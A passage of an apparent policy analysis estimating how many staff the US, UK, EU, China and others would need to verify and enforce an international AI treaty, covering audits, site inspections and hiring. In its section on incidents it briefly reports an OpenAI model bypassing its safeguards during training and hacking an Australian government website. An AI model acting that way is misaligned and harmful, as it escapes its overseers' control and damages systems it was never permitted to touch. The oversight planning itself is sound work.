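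At these shares, the low case of 202 sites worldwide would put 152 sites in the United States and at most 10 in the EU. The chips attributed to China would fill another 11, leaving 29 for everyone else. The low case assumes 100,000 chips per site, about as many as OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running in December 2025. Because the shares measure computing power rather than number of sites, the United States would have fewer than 152 sites if its sites are larger than average.

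Developers are just as concentrated. Of the seven companies counted earlier, five are in the United States, one is in China and one is in France. The calculation below counts models from Google DeepMind, which is based in London, for both the United States and Britain.

### Staff and workload compared

The table labels each input "reported" if a source published it, "estimated" if it follows from published figures, and "assumed" if it was chosen for this calculation.

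| Input | Figure used | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Large sites in the US, EU and China | 152, 10 and 11 | estimated |
| Large sites in the UK, Japan and India | 2 each | assumed |
| Large sites in Singapore | 1 | assumed |
| Large sites in South Korea | 0 | reported |
| Liaison office | 2 people per state | reported for small chemical authorities, assumed for the rest |
| Checking the register | 1 day per site, 4 times a year | assumed |
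| Escorting inspectors | 15 person-days per visit | reported (British chemical inspections) |
| Number of visits | 1 a year per site, plus 1 per model audit | assumed |
| Frontier models | 3 a year per developer | assumed |
| Model audit | 12 person-years | estimated |
| Governance, data and security checks | 1 person-year per model | assumed, within an estimated range of 0.6 to 2.3 |
| Incidents | 2 a year per developer, 3 person-months each | number assumed, time estimated |
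| Permanent post at a site | 5.15 people | estimated |

A LIGHT treaty requires the liaison office, the register and one visit a year to each site. A MIDDLE treaty adds the audits and their site visits, the other checks on developers, and the work on incidents. A HEAVY treaty adds a permanent post at each large site. The calculation assumes that each national authority does all this work in its own country and that international inspectors visit only to check that work.

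CAISI has an estimated 15 to 39 technical employees, assuming that it has 17 to 43 people in total and one support employee for every six to ten technical ones. Japan's figure is based on the assumption that its institute either divides its staff evenly among its teams or has the same share of experts as the British institute.

| State or bloc | Technical staff now | LIGHT | MIDDLE | HEAVY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
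| United States | 15–39 (estimated) | 16 | 214 | 997 |
| China | unknown | 3 | 43 | 99 |
| EU | 20–40 (estimated) | 3 | 43 | 94 |
| United Kingdom | 100+ (reported) | 2 | 42 | 52 |
| Japan | 10–14 (estimated) | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| India | unknown | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Singapore | unknown | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| South Korea | unknown | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Every state in the table could probably staff a LIGHT treaty, because the work is mostly clerical. States differ more under MIDDLE, where the United States needs five times as many people as any other state.

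South Korea's low figure may rise. Its science ministry is buying 13,000 AI chips, which would count as a large site if a treaty set the threshold at 10,000 chips and one company ran at least that many of them in one place.

### The United States

The American workload adds up as follows, using a working year of 1,700 hours, or about 212 days.

| Work | Calculation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Liaison office | – | 2.0 |
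| Register | 152 sites × 4 days | 2.9 |
| Escorts for site visits | 152 visits × 15 days | 10.7 |
| Model audits | 15 models × 12 person-years | 180.0 |
| Governance, data and security checks | 15 models × 1 person-year | 15.0 |
| Incidents | 10 incidents × 3 months | 2.5 |
| Escorts for audit visits | 15 visits × 15 days | 1.1 |
| **MIDDLE** | | **214.2** |
| Permanent posts | 152 sites × 5.15 people | 783.2 |
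| **HEAVY** | | **997.4** |

Under MIDDLE, the United States would be 175 to 199 people short even if CAISI's technical staff did nothing else. CAISI may have more staff than its budget suggests. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the British institute has "more than three times" CAISI's staff. If that comparison counts all staff, and the British institute still has about 250, CAISI could have up to about 80. MIDDLE would still require more than two and a half times that many people.

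The White House's 2027 budget request would add 29 technical posts at CAISI, for a total of 44 to 68. The hardest part of the audits needs about 50 frontier AI researchers, but many of CAISI's technical staff would be engineers or other specialists.

Money is a smaller obstacle. At $350,000 per post, the MIDDLE workload would cost $75 million a year and the HEAVY one $349 million. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on CAISI if it spent the same share of its government budget as Britain does. Even the HEAVY workload would cost less than half that amount.

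Most of the 783 people at the sites would not need to know much about AI, and they could count the chips while on duty. If cameras and regular visits replaced the permanent posts, about 135 people could do the work, and the HEAVY total would fall from 997 to about 350.

CAISI also lacks the authority that a treaty body would need. According to Transformer, neither federal agencies nor AI companies have to act on its findings, and it played only a marginal part in the government's decision to impose export controls on two Anthropic models. In June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* says that staff have left and that the head of NIST is also its acting director. Congress could double the staff without solving these problems, and a treaty partner would have little use for audits that the White House could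 withhold.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has the opposite problem, with many testers and little to inspect. Milton writes that the country does not train frontier models and has not managed to build large data centres. A treaty's register might still include some state-funded supercomputers, which the authority would inspect. The government launched Isambard-AI at Bristol in July 2025, according to DSIT, and has pledged up to £750 million for another supercomputer at Edinburgh, according to Pinsent Masons.

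Under MIDDLE, the British workload depends almost entirely on who audits Google DeepMind. If only the United States does, Britain has no frontier models to audit and needs two people, the same as under LIGHT. If Britain also audits DeepMind, auditing three models a year takes 36 person-years, the other checks take three person-years, and incidents and escorts take less than one. With the two-person office and a few days' work on the register, the total is 42 people.

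The institute has more than 100 technical staff, and its record suggests that they could manage three audits a year. DSIT reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, or about 13 a year if the tests took place between November 2023 and March 2026. Even if 100 people had worked on nothing else throughout, they would have spent at most about 8 person-years on each model, compared with the 12 assumed here. The institute was smaller for much of that time and did a lot of other research, so most of its tests must have been much lighter than a treaty audit.

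The institute could find it harder to supply enough staff at one time than to cover the total work. An audit completed in two months would take 72 people, and the institute would have to stop most of its other work to provide them. Two such audits at once would take 144 people, more than it is known to have.

For the rest of the year, Britain could keep 42 technical staff for its own treaty work and lend about 58 to an international inspectorate, if it were willing to give up their current research. No other state is known to have such a reserve. Milton also wants the institute to set up a team for verification technology. He estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on this research so far, and thinks 15 engineers work on it full time. A £10 million British project would pay for about 38 person-years at the American rate, more than twice what those engineers work in a year.

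### A small state with one foreign-owned data centre

A small country might have no AI developer but host a foreign company's data centre with 100,000 chips. Under LIGHT, it would need two people, as many as a small chemical weapons authority needs. The register would take them four days a year and escorting one visit would take 15 days, so they could do the job alongside other duties.

Under HEAVY, one permanent post adds just over five people, bringing the total to seven. A team as large as the American one at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk would add 30 instead.

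Cameras would not help this state much if it acted alone. The savings calculated earlier come from having one operator watch ten sites, but this state has only one site. It would still need five people to watch the screens day and night, plus visiting inspectors.

The state could easily pay for seven people. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with current chips brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Seven staff at the American rate would cost about $2.5 million a year, which the data centre would earn in about nine hours. The state would also have time to train them. According to the same study, a large data centre takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, and two to three years in most of the other countries examined.

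The greater danger for a small state is an unclear rule about who audits what. If the company trained a frontier model at the site, and the treaty gave the audit to the country where training took place, the state would need another 13 people for each model, some of them frontier researchers. A single model would increase its authority from 7 people to about 20. The treaty could avoid this by giving the audit to the country where the developer has its headquarters, leaving the host to check only the chips.

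### How quickly governments can add staff

These comparisons use present headcounts, which may be a poor guide because a government that signs a treaty would probably hire people to carry it out. The best evidence is the British institute, which started in 2023 and had about 90 technical staff by August 2025, an increase of roughly 50 a year. At that pace, the United States could fill its staffing gap under MIDDLE in about four years.

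This pace of hiring may be hard to sustain. The institute reported more than 100 technical staff for March 2026, so if the true number was close to 100, it added only about ten in the next seven months. A young organisation also has few leavers to replace, whereas an authority with 200 auditors could need about 50 recruits a year just to replace people who leave.

The EU AI Office grew more slowly. Euronews (2025) reported in May 2025 that the Office had 100 full-time posts and planned to have 140 by the end of that year. It had 145 staff in July 2026. If a quarter of the 45 new people joined the safety unit, matching the unit's share of the whole Office, the unit gained about ten people a year. The EU needs up to 23 more technical staff for MIDDLE, and hiring all 23 would take more than two years at that rate.

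Governments could recruit staff before a treaty enters into force. The Council of Europe's AI convention was still not in force two years after it opened for signature, and a country hiring at the British pace could recruit 100 auditors in that time. But it would have to pay them before knowing whether the treaty would ever apply, which few legislatures like to do.

In the United States, the new Super Intelligence Force could make hiring easier. According to Cybernews, its leaders include Scott Kupor, the head of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring rules. The Force is due to recommend ways to strengthen the government's response to AI incidents under existing law, but it has not promised any new posts for auditors.

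### Borrowing staff from other agencies

Moving people is faster than recruiting them, and governments already employ many people with relevant skills:

- Nuclear inspectors know how to use seals and cameras, count stocks and deal with visiting inspectors.
- Cybersecurity agencies can read logs, attack a developer's defences and look for signs of tampering.
- Export-control officials follow the sale of chips and check who ends up with them.
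- Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared data centres.

Most of this experience is more useful for verifying compute than for auditing models. Borrowed staff could therefore fill many of the 783 American site posts but few of the 50 frontier researcher positions.

The United States could borrow staff through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI leads and in which government experts test AI for risks to national security. NIST says that more than ten agencies were taking part in May 2026. If ten agencies each lent three people full time, the authority would gain 30. That could double CAISI's technical staff but would fill at most a sixth of its gap under MIDDLE. CAISI can also bring in outsiders as guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

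Britain already has close links of this kind. The institute's former interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, and AISI says its policy, operations and strategy teams include people from the national security community. The National Cyber Security Centre works with AISI on hacking tests. The October 2026 Budget also included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The lab's biologists could help test whether a model gives dangerous advice.

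Agencies that lend staff to a treaty authority may want them back when the authority also needs them. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. A cyber agency would need all its people on such a day, and so would a treaty authority if the models involved had broken the treaty's rules. Permanent transfers would avoid that conflict, but the agencies would have to replace the staff they gave up.

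### Staff who already have full-time jobs

The headcounts may also make states look better prepared than they are, because the staff already have other work. The EU AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer, and fewer than one and a half employees for each. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

Suppose each body could spare a quarter of its technical staff for a MIDDLE treaty.

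| | Staff available | Staff needed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 25 | 42 | 17 |
| EU | 5–10 | 43 | 33–38 |
| United States | 4–10 | 214 | 204–210 |

On this assumption, even Britain would have too few staff. It could audit two of DeepMind's models a year, which would take 24 person-years, but not the third.

A quarter is probably too low for Britain, though, because some of the institute's current work is close to what the treaty would require. The institute already tests new models before release, and a treaty audit could replace some of those tests. If 17 of its staff already work full time on tests that the treaty would replace, Britain has no shortfall. CAISI has agreements with developers to test models before and after release, according to NIST, and an audit could replace some of those tests too. But the overlap hardly matters for the United States, since all of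 CAISI's technical staff together would cover less than a fifth of the work.

The objection that staff already have other duties is therefore decisive for the EU, where the numbers are close and the staff have laws to enforce. It matters less for Britain, and the American gap is so large that it exists whether or not those duties are counted.

### States that cannot staff an authority

A state with too few experts could leave the technical work to the international inspectorate. In the small state with one data centre, one weekday escort would then replace the five people at the permanent post, so three people would be enough under HEAVY. The state would lose some independence, because without its own engineer it could not tell whether the inspectors had made a mistake or had seen more of the owner's secrets than the treaty allowed. British officials take a technical adviser to chemical inspections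 partly for this reason.

Several states could instead share an authority. Ten small states with one large site each would need about 52 people in total to watch their cameras separately, but only about five if they shared a control room. A shared authority could also employ a few specialists who wouldn't have enough work in any one member state.

EU member states already share part of their AI supervision. Only the AI Office supervises systems whose maker also built the underlying model, although the European Parliament describes exceptions for some fields that have their own national regulators. The European Commission says the Office also supports the member states' own AI bodies. If the EU joined a treaty as a bloc, it would need one liaison office with two staff instead of 27 offices with 54 in total. Some national officials would still have to help with visits, because staff in Brussels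 could not meet inspectors at every airport.

The third option is to accept help. The chemical weapons organisation trains officials from national authorities and helps governments draft the laws that the convention requires. An AI inspectorate could do the same, and a state such as Britain could lend an engineer for a few months while a new authority recruited its own. Training would be enough for staff who keep the register or escort inspectors, but a short course will not teach someone to audit a frontier model.

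Hiring foreigners is also possible but can cause political trouble. EU rules allow the Commission to employ people from outside the EU in some cases. It chose the American economist Fiona Scott Morton for a post with a say in fines on large technology companies, but she withdrew after critics, including the French president, Emmanuel Macron, objected to her nationality. A treaty inspector would have access to more sensitive information than she would have had in that post.

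Even states with no developers and no large data centres would need someone to handle incidents. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. Australia has no known large AI site, so a treaty authority there would have had almost nothing to declare, but it would still have needed someone who could work out what the model had done and ask the United States for the logs. One such investigation a year would take about three person-months.

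### The assumption that changes the ranking most

Changing the effort per audit alters the size of every staffing gap but not the order of the countries. At 4 person-years per audit, the MIDDLE workload falls to 94 people for the United States, 19 for the EU and 18 for Britain. At 36 person-years, it rises to 574, 115 and 114. Britain may then no longer have enough staff, but the United States is still the furthest behind.

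The number of data centres substantially affects only HEAVY. If there were 2,020 sites worldwide instead of 202, with the same shares, the United States would need about 8,100 people and China about 630. The order of the two countries would stay the same.

The answer can reverse depending on who does the checking. The table counts only the model audits, the permanent posts at large sites and, where foreign inspectors fill those posts, one weekday escort per site.

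| Who checks | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Each country checks itself | 963 | 93 |
| Each country inspects the other | 245 | 974 |
| An international inspectorate checks both | 152 | 11 |

If the two countries inspected each other, the American workload would fall by about three-quarters and the Chinese workload would grow tenfold. The United States would need 36 auditors, about the number of technical staff CAISI may already have. China would need 783 people for the American data centres alone, 26 times as many as the United States sent to Votkinsk.

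Cameras would make those numbers more acceptable to both sides, but equipment for checking what the chips compute is still at an early stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the Sheffield engineering firm amodo, describes a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing similar tools against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them. Until such equipment works at full scale, China would have to rely heavily on people for mutual inspection, and there is no public count of how many suitable experts it has.
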